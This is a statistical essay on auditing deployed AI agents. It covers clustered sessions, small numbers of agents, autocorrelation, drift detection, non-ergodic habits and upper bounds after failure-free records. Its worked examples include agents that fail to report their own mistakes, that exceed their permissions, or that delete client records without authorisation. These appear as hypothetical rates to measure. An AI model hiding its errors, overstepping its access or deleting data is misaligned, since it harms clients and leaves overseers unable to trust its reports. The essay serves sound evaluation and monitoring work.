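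*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether such calculations predict real results. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each school maths problem, all made from the same template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and recorded how one model's average score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals had almost the same width in both cases, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

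Qiu then estimated ρ from problems based on 15 of the benchmark's original questions and predicted the results for the other 85. Qiu predicted that using 10 templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. The textbook design effect alone gives only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The pool held perhaps 250, so an average over 100 of them varies less than that formula implies. A firm can make the same correction if it has studied 8 of the 10 deployments it will ever run, but not if it wants to predict future deployments.

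Researchers who run medical trials often can't add groups, because only so many clinics agree to take part. A fixed number of clinics limits a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives the example of five groups per treatment and an effect of half a standard deviation. If ρ exceeds 0.079, the trial cannot reach 80% power even with infinitely many patients per group. For a rate around 75%, half a standard deviation is about 22 percentage points. If ρ is 0.2, a company that gives five agents a new instruction and leaves five others alone has, by the same formula, a power of about 42% at best, so it will probably miss an improvement of that size.

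### Why error bars fail with few agents

The auditor doesn't know *B* and has to estimate it from the differences between the agents. With three agents, this estimate rests on only two independent pieces of information, so it is often far too low. The usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this. If the agents' rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval that uses this multiplier contains the true average only 81% of the time with three agents and 70% with two.

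Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations for each of several designs. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the figure of 1.96 for large samples. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They also simulated grouped questions, such as several about one passage. As expected, ordinary intervals did badly there, but so did intervals with the standard correction for grouping, because that correction relies on having many groups.

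The bootstrap, another common method, estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. For grouped data, the analyst draws whole groups. If the auditor draws samples of three agents from Ash, Birch and Cedar, one sample in 27 will be Cedar three times, and one in 27 will be Ash three times. The resulting 95% interval runs from 66% to 84%, and it can never extend beyond the range of the agents in the record.

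Qiu tested bootstrap intervals on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 repositories. For samples of 40 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository they never did, because every resample drew the same repository again. The bootstrap can work with more groups. In simulations by Gan and colleagues, a version that resamples whole tasks kept its error guarantee with as few as 20 tasks, but they don't rely on its result for a collection with only seven tasks.

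### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to average each agent's sessions and then apply a *t* test to the *k* averages. This method produced the earlier interval of 53% to 97%. The *t* multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, *k* − 1. The next table shows the result for agents whose rates have a standard deviation of 9 points.

| Agents | Most independent sessions they can be worth if ρ = 0.2 | Multiplier | Margin of error, in points |
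| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 12.7 | 81 |
| 3 | 15 | 4.3 | 22 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 30 | 150 | 2.0 | 3 |

Adding a third agent narrows the interval much more than any number of additional sessions with two agents could. Bowyer and colleagues seem too harsh in dismissing *t* intervals for very small samples as too wide to be useful, since an interval of 81 points either way correctly shows that two agents reveal almost nothing about the model. A better objection is that the method assumes roughly bell-shaped variation between agents, which nobody can check with only three. The method also fails if all three agents report every mistake, because the interval then shrinks to a single point.

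MacKinnon and colleagues describe two other standard errors for small numbers of groups. Both enlarge the unexplained differences, because fitting a model to the data makes these differences look smaller than they are. One amounts to leaving out each group in turn and measuring how much the result changes. This one typically gives the most reliable tests, though they are sometimes too cautious. These corrections help when groups differ in size or the analysis includes other variables. They don't help the auditor, because for a plain average over three equally busy agents, both give the same 5.2 points as averaging per agent.

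MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. To test whether the model's true rate could be 50%, the auditor would take each agent's distance from 50%, randomly flip the signs of whole agents, and count how often the flipped data give a result at least as extreme as the real one. With three agents, there are only eight patterns of signs. The real pattern and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the two-sided *p*-value can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25. A *t* test on the same three rates gives 0.04, which is lower only because the test assumes a bell curve. With six agents, the bootstrap's minimum would be 0.03.

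Permutation tests have a similar limit. Suppose the firm has six agents and randomly chooses three to receive a new instruction. Afterwards, those three report 90%, 93% and 95% of their mistakes, and the others report 60%, 66% and 70%. If the instruction did nothing, the six rates would have been the same whichever agents received it. There are 20 ways to choose three agents from six, and only the actual choice and its opposite produce a gap this large. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible with three agents in each group. A *t* test on the same data gives about 0.001. With four agents in each group, the minimum for a permutation test is 2/70, or 0.03. With only one treated agent, the firm would need 19 untreated ones to reach 0.05. The firm could instead create more possible assignments by randomly switching the instruction on and off over time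 for one agent, but the conclusion would then apply only to that agent.

I don't think the 0.10 is a reason to ignore such a result. It means only that randomisation alone can't make the evidence stronger, and that anyone who finds the 27-point gap convincing is also relying on some idea of how much agents normally differ.

### Bringing in outside knowledge

A hierarchical Bayesian model makes that idea explicit by treating the agents' rates as draws from a distribution with an unknown average and spread. The analyst supplies a prior, which describes what values they considered plausible before seeing the data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, a model of this kind was the only method whose intervals were reliable at every sample size.

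This result is less reassuring for three agents than it may appear, because Bowyer and colleagues generated their data with the same distribution of spreads that their model assumed. They also tested the model with other overall success rates, but kept the assumption about the spread. That assumption gives only a 2% chance to a ρ below 0.2, which makes large differences between groups likely. This may suit reading passages, but it would be a strange starting point for three copies of one model doing similar work.

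With two or three agents, the prior largely determines the answer. Two auditors might have no view about the model's average rate but disagree about how much deployments differ. One thinks the standard deviation is about 5 points, the other about 20, and each is as confident as if they had already seen 11 agents. Given the rates of Ash, Birch and Cedar, the first auditor's 95% interval for the model's average is 68% to 82%, and the second's is 52% to 98%. The prior matters more here because it supplies ten pieces of information about the spread, while the three agents supply only two. If the firm had 30 agents with the same average and standard deviation, the two margins of error would be 3 and 5 points, and the disagreement would hardly matter.

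Other work on AI evaluation describes both the benefits and the difficulties of using prior information. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models on three tasks and uses prior information to reduce the noise from a task with few questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls Bayesian methods a promising direction, but it warns that priors can be hard to set and found that some of the Bayesian intervals it tested were too wide.

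A prior is much easier to defend if it comes from earlier data. Qiu took ρ from earlier results and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. For single-attempt scores, the share of intervals containing the true value rose to between 93% and 98% for the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. Results from three earlier systems predicted the spread on SWE-bench nearly as well as results from ten. The correction did worse for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where the share of intervals containing the true value fell as low as 76%.

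A typical ρ from earlier data may still not fit a new system. On SWE-bench, ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across submitted systems. Part of the apparent difference between groups may also come from the tasks they happened to get. After Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the typical ρ between repositories fell from 0.034 to 0.012. Ash, Birch and Cedar may likewise differ only in their shares of hidden mistakes. If so, an auditor who scored noticeable and hidden mistakes separately would find a ρ near zero within each kind.

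### A single agent

*B* cannot be estimated from one agent. The usual estimate divides the squared differences between agents by *k* − 1, which for a single agent gives zero divided by zero. Remedies based on the record can't help, since there is no second agent to compare, resample or leave out. Ash's 84% may still be the best available guess for the model in other deployments, but its 400 sessions contain no information about how wrong that guess might be.

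The margin of error then depends entirely on a value of ρ from outside Ash's log. If ρ is 0.04, Ash's sessions are worth at most 25 independent ones, and the margin is about 14 points either way. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth at most 5, and the margin is about 32 points. An auditor with only Ash's log can estimate ρ better by finding out how much other deployments of the same model have differed, even if each of those has only a few dozen scored sessions.

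## When each session depends on the last

The calculations so far treat an agent's sessions as independent draws at that agent's own rate, like tosses of one biased coin, but a long-running agent's sessions often depend on earlier ones. Suppose Ash finds a duplicate invoice on Monday and can't resolve it until the client answers on Thursday. If Ash leaves the duplicate out of Monday's summary, it will probably leave it out on Tuesday and Wednesday too, so three scores reflect one decision. Memory has a similar effect, because a note from one session is still there in the next. Returning users can also link sessions. If a client thanks Ash for being brief, Ash may write shorter summaries from then on, with less room for errors. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes outputs that come to depend less on the current message and more on earlier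 exchanges, while the user may find the system increasingly helpful.

Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, measures this kind of dependence. At lag 1 it compares each session with the one before it, and at lag 10 with the one ten sessions earlier. When it is positive, neighbouring sessions partly repeat each other, so the log contains less information than the same number of independent sessions would.

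### The first-order model

The simplest model of such a series is the first-order autoregressive model:

*xₜ* − μ = φ(*xₜ₋₁* − μ) + *εₜ*

Here *xₜ* is the score in session *t*, μ is the agent's long-run average, φ is the share of one session's deviation that carries over to the next, and *εₜ* is new random variation. The correlation between scores *k* sessions apart is φᵏ. If φ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for neighbouring sessions, 0.35 at ten sessions apart and below 0.01 at 44.

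The variance of an average depends on the correlation between every pair of sessions. Adding up the pairs gives

variance of the mean = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*n*)φᵏ]

where σ² is the variance of a single score and the sum runs over lags *k* from 1 to *n* − 1. In a long record the bracket approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) calls the long-record value of this bracket the autocorrelation time, the number of dependent observations that are worth one independent observation. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, *n*(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). For 1,000 sessions with φ = 0.9, that is 1,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 53.

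| φ | Sessions worth one independent session | Independent sessions that 1,000 are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 538 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 333 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 176 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 10 |

When scores are 0 or 1, φ is the chance that the agent reports a mistake if it reported the previous one, minus the chance if it did not. A φ of 0.9 would be extreme, since Ash would report 98% of mistakes after a reported one and 8% after an unreported one. With φ = 0.3, the figures would be 89% and 59%. Ash's 400 sessions would then give as much information about its own rate as 215 independent ones, and the interval for that rate would widen only from 80–88% to 79–89%.

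The effective sample size depends on what is measured as well as on the log. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, warn that it can differ between two quantities computed from the same simulation. Ash's choice of tools might hardly vary from week to week while its error reporting changes daily, so the same 400 sessions could be equivalent to 20 independent sessions for studying tool choice and 300 for studying error reporting.

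Keeping only every tenth session leaves sessions that are nearly independent, but it also discards information. Geyer (1992) proved in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that, for a broad class of simulations, this always makes the average less precise. His argument assumes that using an observation takes no work, which isn't true when a human has to score each session. If φ is 0.9, 100 sessions spaced ten apart give an average as precise as 48 independent sessions would, compared with 53 for all 1,000, so the auditor would do 90% less scoring and lose very little precision.

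The first sessions may need separate treatment, because an agent with a nearly empty memory can behave differently than it does a month later. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), which concerns simulations of fluid flow, removes the unsettled early data before calculating the effective sample size.

### When the first-order model doesn't fit

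In the first-order model, dependence fades by the same factor at every step. This may not be true of a bookkeeping agent that closes the accounts every month, because its sessions at the end of March may resemble those at the end of April more than those in mid-April. The auditor can instead estimate the long-run variance, which is the variance of a single score plus twice the sum of the autocovariances at all positive lags. (An autocovariance is an autocorrelation multiplied by the variance.) Dividing the long-run variance by *n* gives the variance of the average for any pattern of dependence that fades fast enough.

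Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, gave the best-known method. For a plain average, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the average from every score.
2. For each lag *j*, multiply each deviation by the deviation *j* sessions later, add the products and divide by *n*.
3. Choose a maximum lag *L*.
4. Start with the variance, and add twice the autocovariance at each lag up to *L*, multiplied by a weight of 1 − *j*/(*L* + 1).
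5. Divide by *n* and take the square root to get the standard error.

The weights ensure that the estimated variance is never negative. The maximum lag is necessary because a record's deviations from its average always sum to zero, so adding the unweighted autocovariances at every lag would give a long-run variance of exactly zero for any record.

The choice of *L* can matter a great deal. For 1,000 sessions with φ = 0.9, a common rule of thumb, 0.75 times the cube root of *n*, gives 7 lags. The standard error is then about 57% of its correct size, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about 74% of the time. *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (2026) sets out a version that chooses *L* from the data. With typical data from this example, it would choose about 23 lags, and the standard error would be 80% of its correct size. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues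 (2018), in *HAR Inference*, report that using more lags than usual greatly reduces false positives with a modest loss of power, and complain that practice has not kept up. They recommend 1.3√*n* lags, which gives 41 here and a standard error 88% of its correct size. They combine this rule with a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96.

Batch means are easier to explain to the firm's owner. The auditor cuts the log into consecutive batches, averages each one and treats the averages as independent observations in a *t* test. The batches have to be long enough that neighbouring averages are nearly uncorrelated. If φ is 0.9, the correlation between neighbouring averages is about 0.52 with 10 sessions per batch but only 0.05 with 100. *A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time* (2010) uses about *n*^(1/3) batches of *n*^(2/3) observations, which for 1,000 sessions means 10 batches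 of 100.

The block bootstrap applies the same idea to resampling. The auditor resamples blocks of, say, 100 consecutive sessions instead of whole agents, and joins ten blocks into each artificial log. This preserves the dependence within each block but breaks it between blocks. The method is most useful for statistics more complicated than an average, such as the median time before Ash reports a mistake. It needs many blocks for the same reason the ordinary bootstrap needs many agents.

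All of these methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow when dependence is strong. Geyer tested batch means and three autocovariance-based estimators on a series of 10,000 values with φ = 0.98. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true average in 87.5% to 91% of 200 simulations. By the formula above, those 10,000 values were equivalent to only about 100 independent ones. *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021) also reports that the Newey–West method gave too many false positives.

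### Why short records hide dependence

An auditor has to estimate φ, and in short records the estimate is usually too low. This is because the auditor doesn't know the true average and has to measure deviations from the record's own average. If Ash happens to be in a good phase throughout a 50-session log, that phase raises the log's average instead of showing up as deviations from it. The remaining deviations are short-lived ups and downs, which look nearly independent.

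Even independent values appear slightly negatively correlated when they are measured from their own sample average. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, notes that in a sample of *n* independent values, the deviations of any two from the sample average have a correlation of −1/(*n* − 1). If one value is above the average, the others must be below it in total. In the first-order model, the estimate of φ is too low by approximately (1 + 3φ)/*n* on average, by a standard approximation. If the true φ is 0.9, 50 sessions give an estimate of about 0.83 on average. The auditor would then think the log was equivalent to nearly 5 independent sessions, when it is equivalent to about 3. The estimated variance of a single score is also too small, because the log has not covered the agent's full range of behaviour. Together, the two errors make the interval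 about 30% too narrow.

### Two trends that seem related

Dependence can also make unrelated things appear related. Yule compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. The ordinary test, which treats the 46 pairs as independent, puts this more than six standard errors from zero, with odds of many millions to one against chance. Yule thought the idea of any causal link between the two, even an indirect one, was absurd.

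He explained the problem with two sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is zero. But in a window much shorter than a cycle, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the most common correlations are close to +1 or −1, the values furthest from the true one. In another example the true correlation was +0.5 and the window covered a fifth of a cycle, yet about one sample in eight gave a correlation below −0.8.

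Series without a regular cycle can behave similarly. Yule built some by keeping a running total of random numbers. In samples of ten totals, if the first is 10 units above the sample's average, the last averages about 6 units below it. Almost any short piece of the series therefore seems to slope up or down, and two sloping pieces are correlated.

Many quantities in an agent's record accumulate over time. Cedar's memory file grows every week, and so does its client's list of suppliers. If Cedar's error reporting declines over the same six months, it will correlate strongly with both, and someone might conclude that a large memory makes agents less willing to report errors. More weeks of data may not help. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, describes Yule's finding that for some series that accumulate this way, the correlation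 doesn't seem to settle on any value as the record grows, even if the two series are independent.

A better check is to compare changes from one week to the next. If reporting fell in the same weeks that the memory file grew unusually fast, the relationship deserves more attention. This check works for Yule's running totals, whose changes are random. It may not work for the other series he built, whose changes were autocorrelated and which slope even more consistently.

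### Drift and sudden change

The discussion of effective sample sizes above assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time. A stationary agent may go through long good and bad phases, but it keeps returning to the same average. The average can also move gradually, which is called drift, or jump from one day to the next, as Claude Code's may have done when Anthropic introduced the bug of March 26. For a stationary agent, an interval around the past average also applies to next month. After a jump, the same interval may describe a mixture of two agents, neither of which performs at the average rate.

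A change in the average looks like dependence between sessions. Suppose an agent reports 90% of its mistakes in 500 sessions and 60% in the next 500, with sessions otherwise independent. Across the whole log, the autocorrelation is about 0.12 at lag 1 and about 0.10 at lag 50. An auditor could mistake this for weak dependence that lasts across many sessions, and report a single rate of 75% with a somewhat wider interval. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021) shows that such changes inflate the estimated autocovariances in general. In some of its simulations, a test that Lazarus and colleagues recommend for dependent data became far too cautious. An analyst who includes many lags to protect against long dependence may therefore miss real effects if the average has changed.

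Change-point detection is a search for the session at which a rate jumped. Once the log is finished, the auditor can split it at every session, compare the rates before and after each split, and keep the largest difference relative to its standard error. Because this search tries hundreds of splits, the usual threshold of about 2 standard errors is too low. The threshold is about 3 if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the log, where one side of the split would be short. An operator who recorded when the model, prompt or tools changed can test those dates without a search, and a threshold of about 2 is enough for a single date.

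The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a common method for monitoring an agent that is still running. The operator first decides what change to look for, such as a fall from 90% to 60% in the share of mistakes the agent reports. An unreported mistake is four times as likely at the lower rate (40% against 10%), so it adds ln 4, or 1.39, to a running total. A reported mistake is less likely at the lower rate, so it subtracts 0.41. The total never goes below zero, and the operator investigates when it reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 7 and independent sessions, false alarms are on average at least 1,100 sessions apart, and the method detects a fall to 60% after a little more than 20 sessions.

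That guarantee fails when sessions are autocorrelated. An agent that steadily averages 90% but has φ = 0.9 begins a spell of unreported mistakes about once every 110 sessions. Of these spells, 62% last six sessions or more, which is long enough to reach the threshold, so the operator would get a false alarm roughly every 180 sessions. Raising the threshold or applying the method to batch averages makes false alarms less frequent but delays the detection of real changes. During a bad spell, the operator may not be able to tell from the scores alone whether the agent will return to its old average. Checking the change log may answer that sooner than running more sessions.

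### What is known about drift in AI agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most striking numbers on drift, but they come from a simulation. The 847 simulated workflows each involved several collaborating agents and lasted the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. Rath combined 12 measures, such as the consistency of answers and the choice of tools, into a stability index. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87% in stable systems and 51% in drifting ones. Rath calls these figures projections. They depend on assumptions about how agents behave, so they can't confirm that real agents drift this fast. The paper also reports *p*-values below 0.001, but simulating more workflows can make a simulated difference significant.

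Rath's rule for detecting drift is still worth considering as a proposal. It compares an agent with its own first 20 interactions, calculates the index over rolling windows of 50, and signals drift when the index is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows. But if the window moves forward one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 interactions, so the second and third add almost no confirmation.

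Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, analysed 58 real conversations between a person and a language model, some with more than a thousand exchanges. They estimated how much each message reduces uncertainty about the next message from the other side. Replacing messages with others from the same conversation lowered this measure by around 90%, so it does respond to whether a message belongs where it is. But only 24 of the 58 conversations gave a measurable result in both directions, and a single author supplied all 58. The measure might detect drift, but there is no evidence yet that it does, because Hafez and colleagues say they did not test it on any known change or estimate its false-alarm rate or detection delay.

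*ContextEcho* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift. It found that over long coding sessions, models from ten organisations lost some of the helpful-assistant manner their developers had trained into them. Compaction, which shortens the history to save space, did not reliably restore that manner, but inserting one exemplary exchange did. The benchmark measures the style of the answers, and the size of the effect depended on which model judged them. The comparison between models also rests on one representative session, with two others as a check, so it is better evidence of how different models respond to that session than of how often long sessions cause drift. The full collection of 57 sessions from 29 donors would be better for estimating how often drift occurs, although most of the donors come from one professional network.

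*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" differently, to mean that an agent exceeds its permissions during a task. The researchers ran every task four times per model. On tasks where a model overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of attempts. If every task had carried the same 30% risk on each attempt, the figure would have been about 39%. Overstepping therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. An agent that gets the same kind of task every week may overstep nearly every week, which could produce a stationary record.

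### When one agent's average is not the general average

Even a stationary record of one agent can mislead an auditor about other deployments of the same model. Suppose that in its first week, each new deployment writes itself a note on how to handle mistakes. The note is equally likely to make the agent report 90% or 10% of its mistakes from then on. An auditor scores 1,000 later sessions of one agent and finds a reporting rate of 90%, with an interval from 88% to 92%. The sessions are independent and show no change point. The interval is correct for this agent, but the average rate over all deployments is 50%.

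A process is ergodic if the long-run average of one unit equals the average over many units. This one isn't, so observing a single agent for longer brings the estimate closer to 90% or 10%, and never to 50%. In the terms used earlier, the variance between agents is 0.16 and the variance within them is 0.09, so the intraclass correlation is 0.64. One agent's sessions, however many, are worth at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6 independent ones. (The 50% is itself a poor description of any particular agent.)

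Occasional switching between habits doesn't help much in practice either. If each session carries a 1 in 5,000 chance that an agent rewrites its note and adopts the other habit, every agent's average eventually approaches 50%. The process is then ergodic, but about 82% of agents would go through 1,000 sessions without switching once. An agent would need roughly 3,200 sessions to provide as much information as one independent observation.

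### One long run or several

Statisticians had a similar argument in the early 1990s about Markov chain Monte Carlo, a computer simulation method for studying probability distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. The computer takes a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. If the walk runs long enough, it visits each region in proportion to the region's probability. The steps are autocorrelated, and nobody knows in advance how long the walk needs to run.

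Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, recommended several independent runs from widely spread starting points. In their companion paper, *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security* (1992), they simulated a grid of 10,000 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, and tracked how strongly neighbours agreed. One run began with random directions and another with all neighbours aligned. By the end of 2,000 steps, each run appeared to have settled, but at different levels, and neither run alone showed any sign of the problem. They added that the easiest way to run into trouble is a "two-chambered space" in which the walk rarely crosses from one chamber to the other. The agents with two habits are in the same situation, because they rarely switch from one habit to the other.

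Geyer argued for one long run. He wrote that one run is enough if it is long enough, and that no number of runs gives a valid answer if they are too short. Disagreement between runs proves that they are too short, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are long enough, since they may all have missed the same region. His example was a distribution shaped like a witch's hat, with a wide flat brim and a tall narrow peak. Many short runs that start at random points on the brim will miss the peak and agree on a wrong answer.

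Geyer then gave an example that counted against his own argument. He had repeated one of Gelman and Rubin's analyses with a run of a million steps and reported that it showed no problems. Before publication, he discovered that he had set up the model incorrectly, so the walk had no stable distribution to settle into. Nothing in the million steps had revealed this. He admitted that a different starting point might have exposed the error, but only if it was far from the values the run normally visited.

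Later practice has mostly followed Gelman and Rubin. Margossian and Gelman recommend at least three runs and a check called R̂ (R-hat), which compares the variation between runs with the variation within them:

R̂ = √((*N* − 1)/*N* + *B̂*/*Ŵ*)

Here *N* is the number of steps per run, *B̂* is the variance of the runs' averages and *Ŵ* is the average variance within a run. R̂ is close to 1 if the runs have all reached the same distribution, and a common threshold for accepting that they have is 1.01. For two agents that settled at 90% and 10%, with 1,000 sessions each, R̂ is about 2.1. For Ash, Birch and Cedar it is about 1.02, which is slightly too high to treat their sessions as three samples from one process.

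The case for several runs is even stronger for agents than for simulations. Geyer could rely on a mathematical guarantee that a properly constructed walk eventually reaches every region. Nothing guarantees this for an agent, whose memory keeps growing and may never return to an earlier state. Margossian and Gelman do agree with Geyer that extra runs cannot make up for runs that are too short, because each run has to settle before its results count. If agents take a week to form a habit, observing a hundred of them for a day would not reveal it.

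Geyer's warning about agreement also applies. If three agents choose their habits independently, the chance that all three choose the same one is one in four, and the auditor would then see no disagreement. With six agents the chance is about 3%. But if the firm starts all six with a copy of Ash's memory file, they may all inherit Ash's note, and the auditor could learn nothing from their agreement about what a fresh deployment would do.

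## What a long record without failures shows

Operators often care most about something an agent has never done. Suppose the auditor reads 100 sessions each from Ash, Birch and Cedar and finds no case where an agent deleted a client's records without permission. The observed rate and its usual standard error are both zero, which would imply that the auditor knows the true rate exactly.

### The rule of three

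If agents delete records in a share *p* of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rate of 2% would produce 300 clean sessions only 0.2% of the time, so the auditor can practically rule it out. A rate of 0.5% would produce them 22% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

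The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 clean sessions, the rate could still be as high as 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications, if there were more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for smaller numbers, and it gives an upper limit of 28% for the AISI models with about nine clean runs each.

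The 1% limit is correct for Ash, Birch and Cedar themselves if their sessions are independent. For other deployments of the same model, the record is a sample of only three agents. If the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.2, the 300 sessions are equivalent to just under 15 independent ones, and no events in 15 sessions gives an upper limit of about 18%.

That 18% is only an approximation. The design effect describes how clustering changes the variance of an average, but the upper limit depends on the chance of a record with no events at all, and two populations of agents with the same ρ can differ greatly in that chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the substitution a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This model assumes that each agent has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and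 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). The chance that one agent produces *m* clean sessions is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *m* − 1)/(α + β + *m* − 1)

Each factor is larger than the one before, because every clean session makes it more likely that the agent has a low failure rate. With three agents, the auditor cubes the product, sets it equal to 0.05 and solves for the average rate. The table compares the result with those under other assumptions.

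| Assumption about other deployments | Upper limit after 100 clean sessions per agent | After 4,000 per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All have the same rate | 1% | 0.025% |
| ρ = 0.2, using the effective sample size | 19% | 18% |
| ρ = 0.2, rates follow a beta distribution | 7% | 3.5% |
| ρ = 0.2, some agents never do it and the rest share one rate | 26% | 26% |

The beta-binomial model gives a much lower limit than the effective sample size does, but the last row shows that this result depends on the shape of the curve. The auditor can't check that shape, or estimate ρ, from a record that contains only zeros. Without any assumption about how agents differ, each agent counts as one observation. The share of deployments that would eventually delete records could then be as high as 63%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/3).

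A clean record can also mislead when failures come in clusters. An agent might start deleting records about once in 1,000 sessions and then continue for 100 sessions on average. It would delete records in 9% of sessions over the long run, yet have a 67% chance of getting through any given 300 sessions without an incident. Salako and Zhao (2022) model this kind of dependence in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and find that, in some scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than one with a few. A few isolated failures would be evidence that one failure doesn't usually lead to another.

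### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone deployed AI agents. Safety rules for civil aircraft call for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing could show that software meets such a target. They found that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

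*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. Someone who wants even odds of a billion further hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. 300 clean sessions give roughly even odds that the next 300 will also be clean.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a good development process could make up for the limits of testing. If all ten of a developer's previous systems met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting it. The remaining 8% chance that it falls short is far too high for an aircraft. Combining the developer's history with a long test helps, but not dramatically. An observer who can test a system for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that it will run for a million without failing, essentially has to believe it is that reliable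 before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone can demonstrate, though some readers had taken this work to set one at about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but with more tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test program recognises a failure when one occurs.

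*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 11 billion.

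Testing is practical for more frequent events. About a month without crashes could show that the fleet's rate of reported crashes is no higher than that of human drivers. An operator can quickly learn whether an agent makes a mistake in one session out of 50, but would need about 3 million independent sessions without a mistake to rule out a rate of one in a million.

### Conservative Bayesian bounds

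The usual way to reduce these numbers is to use existing knowledge of the system. In a Bayesian analysis, this means choosing a prior, and the choice has a large effect on the result when the record contains no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, but can often justify a single statement such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below ε". Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

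Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most *p*, a less demanding limit. After a clean record, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. A system that only barely fails the requirement is the hardest kind of bad system to expose by testing. The resulting confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

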